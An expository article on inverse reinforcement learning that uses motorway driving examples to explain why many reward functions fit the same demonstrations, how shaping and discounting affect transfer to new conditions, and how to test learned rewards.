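# Resolving ambiguity in reward functions learned from demonstrations, and its effect on how well policies generalise

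## Reward functions, demonstrations and what it means to generalise

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from demonstrations. Demonstrations are recorded sequences of the situations an expert, such as a human driver, faced and the actions the expert took. A reward function is a rule that scores situations and actions, and the expert presumably tries to maximise the total score over the long run. An engineer can then train a machine to maximise the same score. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it and named its main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Later writers mostly call this ambiguity.

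Driving suits learning a reward function from demonstrations because people can drive well but are bad at explaining how they do it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down exactly how the different aims trade off.

A driver in the right-hand lane of a motorway comes up behind a slow truck, moves into the left lane and passes. The recording contains positions, speeds and steering angles, but not the driver's motive. The driver may have wanted to go faster, disliked being close behind a truck, or preferred the left lane. All three explanations fit the recording, and on this stretch of road it makes no difference which is right.

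### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the driver's situation as a Markov decision process. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook account. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next: the car's lane and speed, the gap to the truck, and the speed of traffic on the left. The actions are staying in lane and changing lane. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and the reward function R(s, a) scores taking action a in state s.

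A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from there on,

V(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. In every state, the best policy picks the action with the highest Q.

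Suppose each step lasts one second and the reward is speed in hundreds of kilometres per hour. The truck travels at 80 km/h, so staying behind it earns 0.8 per step. The left lane moves at 100 km/h and earns 1.0. Changing lane takes one step, which earns nothing, and a solid line begins just ahead, so this is the driver's only chance to change. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 and changing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1.0/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the driver changes lane. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 1.6 and 1.0, so the driver stays behind the truck, although the reward function is the same. The driver's choice therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the reward function.

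### Copying the driver or inferring the reward

The most direct way to use a recording is to copy it. Behaviour cloning does this without a reward function, using supervised learning with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs. For a policy that outputs probabilities, training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs (see the survey *Physical AI*, 2026). This loss penalises the policy for giving a low probability to an action the driver took.

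The known weakness is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters in use. A small steering error puts the car somewhere the driver never was, the next error there is likely to be larger, and the errors compound. Low error on the recording therefore does not guarantee success in a closed-loop test, where the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next. In DAgger, one remedy that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the learner drives, the expert says what to do in the states it reached, and the learner is retrained on the answers. *Physical AI* attributes failures of imitation to factors such as data coverage and training choices rather than to supervised learning itself.

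IRL starts with the same recording and the same decision process, but with the reward unspecified, and searches for the reward that best explains the behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it in roughly these terms in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The search also requires an assumption about how the driver's reward leads to their actions. The simplest is that the driver always chooses the best action.

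### An expert who sometimes picks the worse action

Real drivers do not always choose the best action, and a common alternative allows for this. An entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus, of weight λ, for keeping its choices spread out. (Entropy measures the spread.) Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the resulting policy: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), or in full

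π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′ and Q now includes any bonus still to come. In the truck scene no choices remain after this one, so there is no later bonus and the Q values are still 8 and 9. With λ = 1 the probability of changing lane is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸), about 0.73. With λ = 0.25 it rises to 0.98, and with λ = 4 it falls to 0.56. As λ approaches zero the driver always takes the better action.

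This expert's mistakes are informative because their frequency shows how much better one action is than another. A driver who always chose the best action would change lane every time, however small the advantage. If the driver instead changes lane 73 times in 100, the two Q values differ by about one λ, since log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. The frequencies don't determine the Q values themselves, because values of 108 and 109 would produce the same 73 per cent when λ is 1. Q also combines the immediate reward with the rewards the driver expects later, and Cao and colleagues call separating the two the fundamental challenge of IRL.

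Maximum entropy IRL, the family of methods built around this kind of expert, was the most popular formulation when Gleave and Toyer wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the true relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is far more complex than any of the standard models, including this one.

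### Why a reward might outlast a policy

The original argument for learning a reward function comes from Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*: the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the car's speed, the truck's speed, the left lane's speed and the gap can each take ten values, a policy is a table of 10,000 entries, whereas the speed reward is succinct enough to write in one line.

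The other two adjectives matter more here. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward still applies. Suppose the car now tows a caravan and a lane change takes three seconds. Changing lane is then worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.3 and staying is worth 8, so a policy retrained on the speed reward stays in its lane. The cloned policy still changes lane 73 per cent of the time. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a robot that must cross a city quickly. If it only copies the expert's turns, it fails at the first junction the expert never visited, but a learned reward for fast roads with few stop signs still lets it choose a turn there.

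*OPIRL* (2021) trained policies on simulated control tasks and then changed the dynamics. Policies that imitation methods had learned directly were near-optimal in the original environment but failed to move forward in the changed one. A new policy trained in the changed environment on OPIRL's learned reward solved the task. No other method in the comparison did, so having a learned reward to transfer evidently does not guarantee success.

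Russell's argument concerns the driver's actual reward, but IRL only finds a reward that fits the recording. Of the three explanations of the lane change, the second could be a reward of 0.8 per second close behind a truck and 1.0 clear of it, and the third a reward of 0.8 per second in the right lane and 1.0 in the left. Both give nothing for the second spent changing lane. Under either reward, the Q value is 8 for staying and 9 for changing, so no number of recordings of this scene can tell the two rewards apart. In other scenes, their best policies soon differ. The table shows the best policy under each reward, with the value of changing lane followed by the value of staying.

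| Reward | Recorded scene | Left lane queuing at 60 km/h | Truck in the left lane, right lane clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | changes (9 v 8) | stays (5.4 v 8) | stays (7.2 v 10) |
| Distance from the truck | changes (9 v 8) | changes (9 v 8) | stays (7.2 v 10) |
| Left lane | changes (9 v 8) | changes (9 v 8) | changes (9 v 8) |

If the driver cared about speed but the engineer learned the left-lane reward, the new car would join the queue and collect a true reward of 5.4 instead of the possible 8. The difference of 2.6 is its policy's suboptimality, or regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best policy in the same environment.

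Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe the general problem that many rewards can be consistent with an expert's behaviour yet lead to different policies in a new environment. The feasible set is the set of all rewards consistent with that behaviour. Under each of the common models of behaviour, it has many members even when the expert's policy is known exactly. For an expert who always acts optimally, it even includes the reward that is zero everywhere. Disambiguation is any step that shrinks the set or chooses among its members. Some differences between members are harmless. For example, potential shaping adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

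Ambiguity in the reward does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and gap. If a policy's expected discounted feature totals are within ε of the expert's, it then earns within ε of the expert's reward, for any weights of length at most one. Their algorithm can therefore do nearly as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward. But the feature totals depend on the dynamics, so matching them on one road does not ensure a match on another. Economists met the same problem in the 1970s. The Lucas critique, which Cao and colleagues cite, is that people change how they make decisions when the rules around them change, so a model fitted to the old decisions mispredicts the new ones. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the specific reward, not just one that reproduces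 past behaviour.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Writers on this subject use "generalise" to mean different things. Arora and Doshi mean extrapolating to states and actions missing from the demonstrations, and starting the task from somewhere else. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) use it in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* to mean coping with novel traffic, conditions and interactions. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes IRL with methods that transform the reward. For someone who needs a learned reward to keep working, it seems more useful to ask what has changed since the demonstrations were recorded.

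**New starting points or goals.** The car joins the same motorway at a different junction, which in theory is the easy case. Skalse and Abate show that if the learned and true rewards share the same best policies in an environment, they still share them when the starting state changes. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and that every state is reachable, and this guarantee is weaker with a finite set of recordings. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that a maximum-entropy method overfitted in a small navigation task. It gave high reward only close to the states the expert had visited, so a new policy has little to learn from elsewhere. Their alternative adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better. It more than doubled the baselines' success rate in the harder generalisation tests, which used robotic control tasks rather than driving.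 A new destination changes part of the reward, so the learned reward still applies only if it takes the destination as an input.

Under **new dynamics**, the driver's preferences and the road are the same, but the car is heavier or the surface is wet. This is the standard setting for reward transfer, in which a new policy is trained on a learned reward in conditions that differ from those of the demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a learned reward as ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under every member of the set, the best policy for the learned reward is at most ε suboptimal under the true reward.

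Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee a learned reward that yields an optimal policy under arbitrary new dynamics or a new discount factor. They presumed that small changes would do little harm, but left the question open. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that robust transfer cannot be guaranteed even when the new dynamics or discount factor are close to the old. These results rule out guarantees, but a particular learned reward may still transfer well. The results may also not hold when the form of the reward is restricted. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a reward identified up to an added constant yields an optimal policy in any environment that shares that reward.

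**New road layouts or traffic.** When only a single car is modelled, other drivers are part of the dynamics, so new traffic is formally a case of new dynamics. It deserves separate treatment because it usually brings new states as well, such as a roundabout, a lane that ends or a cyclist. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), if the states reachable in training and in use are very different, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward in the new states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases. A reward written in terms of speed and gaps can at least score a roundabout, but it may not score it as the driver would. Moving from a simulator to a real road tends to combine this problem with the previous one, since Hu and colleagues list sensor noise, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users among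 the differences.

**New users' preferences.** The next passenger gets carsick and would rather stay behind the truck. The true reward has changed, so even perfect recovery of the first driver's reward would not help. The engineer needs new information about the new person. Hu and colleagues therefore list customisation as a challenge separate from generalisability.

A method can therefore succeed at one of these and do nothing for another, or even make it worse. Recording the same driver at fifty more junctions fills in missing states, but if the left lane is the fast one at all of them, the speed and left-lane rewards remain as hard to tell apart as before. Pooling recordings from a thousand drivers covers far more roads and traffic, but it also blends their preferences into a reward that may not match any one driver's.

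## Working out which rewards the demonstrations cannot tell apart

An engineer can work out most of the ambiguity that a set of recordings leaves in the reward before choosing a method to resolve it. This ambiguity depends on the states, the actions, the dynamics and the assumed model of the driver, but not on the learning algorithm. For a small problem, simple algebra is enough to derive it.

### Constants, scale and shaping

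The simplest ambiguity is between rewards that differ by a constant. Adding c to the reward for every state and action adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q value, so no comparison between actions changes. This assumes that the task never ends. If a car's trip ends on arrival and no reward counts after that, a reward of −1 per second makes the car hurry, but adding 2 to make the reward +1 per second makes it dawdle.

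Multiplying the reward by a positive number also doesn't change which action is best, but it can change how often an entropy-regularised driver takes that action. In the earlier lane-change scene, doubling the reward raises the share of lane changes from 73 to 88 per cent. An engineer can recover the reward's scale from this share only if they know λ, because doubling λ as well brings the share back to 73 per cent.

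Potential shaping causes most of the trouble. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole drive the additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second step subtracts the same amount, and so on down the line, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Nothing limits the size of Φ.

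A simplified version of the truck scene shows how misleading the result can look. The car is either behind the truck (state 0) or on a clear road (state 1). Each second, it can keep its lane and stay in the same state, or change lane and move to the other. The true reward is 1 for every second that starts on the clear road and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.5. We give state 0 a potential of 0 and state 1 a potential of 4.

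| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | True Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind truck, keep | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Behind truck, change | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear road, keep | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Clear road, change | 1 | −3 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to change lane once and then stay on the clear road. In each state, the better action's Q value is 0.5 higher than the other's under both rewards. Shaping also leaves the gaps between an entropy-regularised driver's Q values unchanged, so that driver's mistakes don't help tell the two rewards apart. Yet anyone reading the shaped reward would think it described a driver who enjoys changing lanes and dislikes clear roads.

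### A different reward for every choice of values

Cao and colleagues worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for an entropy-regularised driver whose policy and dynamics the engineer knows exactly. The derivation is short. In the formula for this driver's policy, the sum in the denominator equals exp(V(s)/λ), where V(s) is the value of the state including the entropy bonus. Taking logarithms gives

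λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Writing f for the reward, as Cao and colleagues do, and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Any reward that produces the policy must have this form, where V is that reward's value function. They prove the converse, that replacing V with any function v of the state gives the only reward for which π is the driver's policy and v is the value function.

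We can check this by adding γE[v(s′)] to both sides of the formula containing v, which makes the left side the Q value and the right side λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by λ, exponentiating and summing over the actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. Cao and colleagues then rule out any other solution. The smallest difference between another solution and v is at least γ times itself, so it can't be negative, and the largest is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The difference is therefore zero everywhere.

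The policy therefore contains no information about the value function. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward has 100 unknown values. The five probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy gives four independent numbers per state, or 80 in all. That leaves 20 unknowns free, one for each state. More recordings of the same driver in the same conditions improve the estimates of the 80 numbers but still leave 20 unknowns free. Splitting the road into finer states doesn't help either, because with five actions a fifth of the reward values always stays free.

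Of those 20 degrees of freedom, one is the harmless constant and the other 19 are potential shaping. The rewards given by two choices of v differ by exactly a shaping term. An engineer can list the degrees of freedom state by state. Raising v by one in a particular state raises the reward of every action there by one, and lowers the reward of every action in any state by γ times that action's chance of leading to the particular state.

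Setting v to zero everywhere gives an especially suspect member of the feasible set, the reward λ log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the driver took more often. The dynamics and the discount factor then drop out of the formula, so zero remains the value function in any environment. A car trained on this reward with the same entropy bonus will therefore reproduce the driver's old policy everywhere, with or without a caravan. The result is the same as behaviour cloning, yet this reward fits the recordings exactly as well as the true reward does.

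In practice the 80 numbers are also unreliable. The formula uses the logarithm of each probability, so if the driver takes an action once in a thousand times and we estimate once in a hundred, its reward shifts by 2.3λ. If the driver never takes an action in the recordings, the estimated logarithm is minus infinity. This presumably happens most often with dangerous manoeuvres.

A task with a deadline is an exception. Suppose the reward function doesn't change over time, the engineer knows what the final state is worth, and the recordings show how the driver's policy changes as time runs out. At the last step only the immediate reward and the known final reward matter, so that step shows how the actions in each state compare. Earlier steps then show how the states compare. Cao and colleagues proved that this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the driver can reach every state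 at a common time and the available actions lead to varied enough mixtures of states. Motorway recordings seldom come with a known deadline, so the result may suit a parking manoeuvre better than an ordinary drive.

### Drivers with less informative mistakes

The count of 20 free values depends on the entropy-regularised model. For a driver who always acts optimally, the equation holds only for the best action in each state. For every other action, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state falls short of v(s) by an unknown amount. With one best action per state, that adds 80 unknown shortfalls to the 20 free values. The recordings then confine the 100 reward values to a region without fixing any of them.

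*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) showed that the earlier result is a consequence of entropy regularisation and can fail for other models of an imperfect expert. For example, under a model that uses the sparse Tsallis entropy, a different measure of spread, the expert may give poor actions zero probability. The demonstrations then give the engineer little information about how poor those actions are.

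The result can also fail when the driver is obeying a safety constraint. Suppose a driver wants to go fast but keeps the expected total risk below a limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, for a broad class of regularised experts, this driver behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is speed minus a fixed weight times the risk. Standard IRL can recover that combined reward, but the weight is specific to the road where the demonstrations were recorded. On an emptier road, where the driver would stay below the limit even without trying to, the correct weight is zero, and the learned reward makes the car drive more cautiously than necessary. On a more dangerous road, the weight may be too low to keep the car within the limit.

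### What happens when the road changes

The shaped reward in the truck example did no harm on the original road. Now suppose the truck moves over whenever a car comes up behind it. In state 0, keeping lane then leads to the clear road, while changing lane puts the car behind the truck again. State 1 works as before. Under the true reward, the car should keep its lane, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.

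If an engineer has stored the shaped reward as a table of states and actions, the trained car will behave differently. Changing lane behind the truck still earns 2 a second, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 if the car does it for ever. Keeping lane earns nothing at first and leads to the clear road, where the best the car can now get is −1, by changing straight back. The car therefore weaves from lane to lane behind the truck for ever and earns a true return of 0, when it could have earned 1. A car that starts on the clear road does no better, because it immediately moves behind the truck and starts weaving too.

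The size of the error has a simple formula. In the new environment, the tabulated reward equals a harmlessly shaped version of the true reward plus

γ(E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)]),

where the two expectations use the old and new dynamics. In the example this term is a bonus of 2 for changing lane behind the truck and a penalty of 2 for keeping lane. It vanishes wherever the dynamics haven't changed. Elsewhere it can be no larger than γ times the probability that has moved between next states times the spread of Φ. With a spread of 4, moving one per cent of the probability changes the reward by at most 0.02. With no limit on the spread there is no limit on the damage, and this is why theorists can't offer a guarantee even for tiny changes in the dynamics.

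It also means some of the ambiguity is harmless. In the polite-truck scene, the trained car still behaves correctly as long as the clear road's potential is less than 2/3 above the truck's and less than 2 below it. For this scene, the engineer needs only a reward from that range, not the true one.

Shaping computed from the actual next state would have transferred completely. Suppose the engineer had stored the rule "true reward plus 0.5Φ(s′) minus Φ(s)" instead of four numbers. The rule gives 0 + 2 − 0 = 2 when keeping lane leads to the clear road, and 0 when changing lane leaves the car behind the truck. The additions cancel along the new route as they did along the old one, and the car keeps its lane. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards rank all possible distributions over drives the same way exactly when they differ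 only by this kind of shaping and a positive scale.

Letting the reward depend on the next state does not solve the problem by itself, however. In the original recordings, keeping lane behind the truck never leads to a clear road, so the recordings do not constrain the reward for that transition. If the learned reward can take any value for each combination of state, action and next state, the 20-state problem has 2,000 unknowns, and the policy still fixes only 80.

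Even the next-state form fails if the discount factor γ changes, because the shaping terms cancel only when γ is the same throughout. If we train on the shaped reward for the original road with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the bonus of 2 for changing lane no longer makes up for the shaped rewards that follow on the clear road. The best policy under the shaped reward is then to stay behind the truck for ever, which earns a true return of 0 when 9 was possible. If the clear road has a potential of 100, raising γ from just 0.50 to 0.51 is enough to cause the same failure.

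Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that transfer to arbitrary dynamics and constraints requires the engineer to know the reward up to a constant. Their rewards depend only on the state and the action, so this agrees with the result about next-state shaping. The error term above is zero for every possible change in the dynamics only if Φ is the same in all states, which makes the shaping a constant. In the 20-state problem, the engineer must determine 19 of the 20 free values. The engineer can do this with recordings from two sufficiently different environments or, in some environments, by assuming that the reward depends on the state alone.

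Requiring a learned reward to work under all possible dynamics is demanding, and most engineers don't need it. A car, for example, will meet only some new dynamics. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly points out that training an optimal policy for a given new environment doesn't require the exact reward.

### Whether the ambiguity matters

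*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* sets out a general test for whether ambiguity in the reward matters. Let D(R) be the data that a reward R would generate, such as the driver's policy, and let U(R) be whatever the engineer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy for a heavier car. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same D also have the same U. If two rewards have the same D but different U, no algorithm can guarantee the right answer from that kind of data alone, however much it has.

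The three rewards that could explain the motorway driver's lane change are for speed, for distance from the truck and for being in the left lane, and they all give the same D. If the new car will only meet trucks in the left lane with a clear road on the right, the engineer only has to rule out the left-lane reward. If traffic will sometimes be queuing in the left lane, the engineer also has to distinguish the speed reward from the distance reward.

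What counts as U also depends on how well the training works. Recordings of a driver who always acts optimally are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but usually not to rank the others. For example, a driver who never crashes behaves the same whether the penalty for a crash is 10 or 10,000. The size of the penalty doesn't matter if the car is trained perfectly, but real training often stops short of the best policy, and choosing between two flawed policies requires knowing how bad a crash is. An entropy-regularised driver's policy does determine the whole ranking, as long as the environment stays the same and the model of the driver is right.

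The paper also identifies an ambiguity, unrelated to values, that arises when an action can lead to several next states, because behaviour then depends only on the average reward over those states. Suppose braking on ice stops the car half the time and lets it slide half the time. A reward of 2 for stopping and 0 for sliding has the same average as 0 for stopping and 2 for sliding, so a driver's behaviour on ice can't reveal which is right. On a dry road, where braking always works, the first reward favours braking and the second doesn't. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more extreme example, in which an agent moves around a grid and sometimes slips diagonally. Two rewards that are equivalent on the slippery grid are exact opposites once the agent stops slipping.

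The table collects these ambiguities for tasks that never end. "Visible" means that the change would alter the recorded behaviour.

| Change to the reward | Visible with an always-optimal driver? | Visible with an entropy-regularised driver? | Can it alter the best policy under new dynamics? | Can it alter the best policy under a new discount factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | No | No | No | No |
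| Multiplying by a positive number | No | Yes, if λ is known | No | No |
| Shaping, stored by state and action | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shaping, computed from the actual next state | No | No | No | Yes |
| Moving reward between possible next states | No | No | Yes | No |
| Making a rejected action worse still | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All this assumes that the driver visits every state. If no driver could reach a state, its reward can take any value without affecting the demonstrations. If the driver always acts optimally, the rewards in reachable states that the driver avoids can also vary widely, as long as they don't make those states worth visiting.

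### When the model of the driver is wrong

The feasible set contains the true reward only if the driver behaves as the model assumes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out which errors each standard model can tolerate and still rank policies correctly. A model that assumes the driver is always optimal cannot tolerate any. The entropy-regularised model still gives the right ranking if the engineer has the wrong λ, since that only rescales the reward, but any other error can make the ranking wrong.

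The closely related Boltzmann-rational model works for a wider range of drivers. It applies the same exponential formula to ordinary Q values, without any bonus for keeping later choices spread out. An engineer who uses it will find the best policy for the original environment if the driver takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. An entropy-regularised driver doesn't always meet this condition, because such a driver values having several decent options later and may therefore most often choose an action that isn't the best by reward alone.

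Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious. In the motorway scene with the solid line, an impatient driver with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 changes lane only 35 per cent of the time. An engineer who assumes γ = 0.9, and correctly assumes that the truck's lane gives a reward of 0.8 a second, will infer that the left lane gives only 0.82 instead of 1.0, mistaking the driver's impatience for near-indifference to speed. The paper proves that, for all the standard models, any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can stop the inferred reward from being even roughly correct.

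People may not have a constant discount factor. Many behavioural scientists think that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. It leads people to change their minds. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone considering a gym membership. Joining costs 1, the workout costs 16 and the later benefit is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 in advance, so the person joins. When it is time to work out, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals. Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, if a person discounts in any other way, IRL can't recover enough about their reward to identify the best policy.

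Every finite set of recordings produces small errors in the estimated policy, and these can also matter, especially when the driver is nearly indifferent. A driver who changes lane 51 per cent of the time is almost impossible to tell apart from one who does so 49 per cent of the time, yet their preferences are opposite. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that requiring the reward to have a minimum size doesn't exclude such cases, because a large potential can make the reward bigger without making the driver care any more about the choice.

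These worst-case results show that some reward consistent with the data is badly wrong, but not that a given algorithm will pick it. Several of them also weaken if the engineer can rule out most rewards in advance. For instance, if the engineer knows that the true reward is given for only one transition, no two candidates differ by shaping. The experimental evidence is a little more encouraging. According to the same paper, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

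## Deciding how to test a learned reward

A test can only show that disambiguation helped if the rewards that fit the recordings would lead to different driving in the test. For the speed, distance and left-lane rewards, that means including scenes such as the queue in the left lane, not just more slow trucks on the right. An engineer can look for such conditions in advance by working out the best policy in the proposed test for each of several rewards that fit the recordings.

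The natural score is suboptimality, which requires knowing the true reward. Researchers usually simulate the expert so that they know it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained an expert policy on a known reward, hid that reward from the learning algorithm, and then used it to score the result. The weakness is that a simulated expert, unlike a person, tends to behave just as the algorithm assumes.

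### What to carry over

IRL methods often produce a policy along with the reward. When the conditions change, the engineer can keep only the reward and train a new policy on it. This is the strictest test of the reward, because nothing else is carried over from the old environment. Keeping only the policy tests imitation, because the learned reward is not used. The engineer can also keep both and fine-tune the old policy on the learned reward. Szot and colleagues distinguish this protocol from training a new policy.

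Fine-tuning takes less compute, but its results are harder to interpret. A policy that starts out good may still look good after brief training on a bad reward because it has not had time to get worse.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show how much results can differ between the protocols. In their maze, an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. One of the methods they tested, Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a reward and a policy together. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2, where higher is better, and the policy that AIRL trained alongside a state-only reward scored −5.4. But a new policy trained on that same reward in the same maze scored −27.3, so testing only AIRL's own policy would have missed the problem with the reward. When the wall was moved, a new policy trained on the learned reward scored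 −22.7, compared with −6.6 for one trained on the true reward.

### Ruling out other explanations

The main comparison is between the same method with and without the disambiguating step. Both versions need the same recordings, features and policy optimiser, and about the same amount of tuning. If the step uses extra recordings from a second road, the version without it should get the same number of extra recordings from the first road. Otherwise, any improvement may just come from having more data.

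*f-IRL* (2020) compared its learned rewards with AIRL's without using the same optimiser for both. The task was to transfer a learned reward for walking from a simulated four-legged robot to one with two disabled legs. The researchers trained policies on their own rewards with the optimiser SAC. They could not reproduce AIRL's published performance, so they copied its scores from Fu and colleagues, who had used a different optimiser. The difference between the two methods' scores therefore reflects the optimiser as well as the reward.

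Several other comparisons are worth including:

- **Behaviour cloning on the same recordings.** This shows whether learning a reward was worth the trouble at all.
- **A policy trained on the true reward in the new conditions.** This shows how well the optimiser can do. In Gleave and colleagues' altered maze, a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences scored −5.0, which beat the −6.6 for the true reward. No policy can beat the best policy for the true reward on that reward's own scale, so training must have fallen short by at least 1.6, and gaps of that size say little about the rewards.
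- **A control in which the environments do not differ.** Ambiguity is harmless there, so disambiguation shouldn't help. If it does, the new reward is probably just easier to train on, and some of the gain in changed conditions may have the same cause. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a control with equivalent dynamics, and all their methods performed similarly.
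- **Several versions of the learned reward.** Rewards keep changing during training, and a researcher could pick a lucky moment. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarded against this by training new policies on six saved versions of each reward, five of them chosen at random, with five random seeds.

### Suboptimality after retraining

Training a new policy on the learned reward and scoring it under the true reward measures what the engineer cares about, but only in the conditions tested. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

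Averages can hide rare failures. If a policy trained on the learned reward is optimal on 99 roads but falls 10 short of the optimal return on the hundredth, its average suboptimality is 0.1 and its worst case is 10. The worst case seems the better guide where safety matters, but it depends heavily on which roads the tester includes, and the car could do worse on an untested road, so it makes sense to report both.

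Even if a learned reward fits demonstrations from two environments well, testing it still requires training a new policy on it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the negative of the true reward explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. The experts' actions don't affect what happens next in one environment and barely affect it in the other. In a third environment, where actions matter, the policy trained on the negative reward does badly.

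### Distances between rewards

Comparing rewards directly requires no training, so the result doesn't depend on how well training went. Subtracting one reward from the other and taking the length of the result (the L2 distance) doesn't work, because shaping and scaling can make equivalent rewards look far apart. In the earlier two-state truck example, the true and shaped rewards are 4.9 apart, yet they rank all policies the same way on the original road.

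Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first removes the shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states drawn at random and A is a random action. Raising the potential of the current state s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the subtracted average of R(s, A, S′) equally, so the change cancels. The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores scale.

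The choice of transitions can greatly change the EPIC distance between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except at a spot beyond the wall, well away from the best path, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Over an expert's transitions, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, as small as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. The distance was 0.017 over random movements and 0.397 over a mixture of the two.

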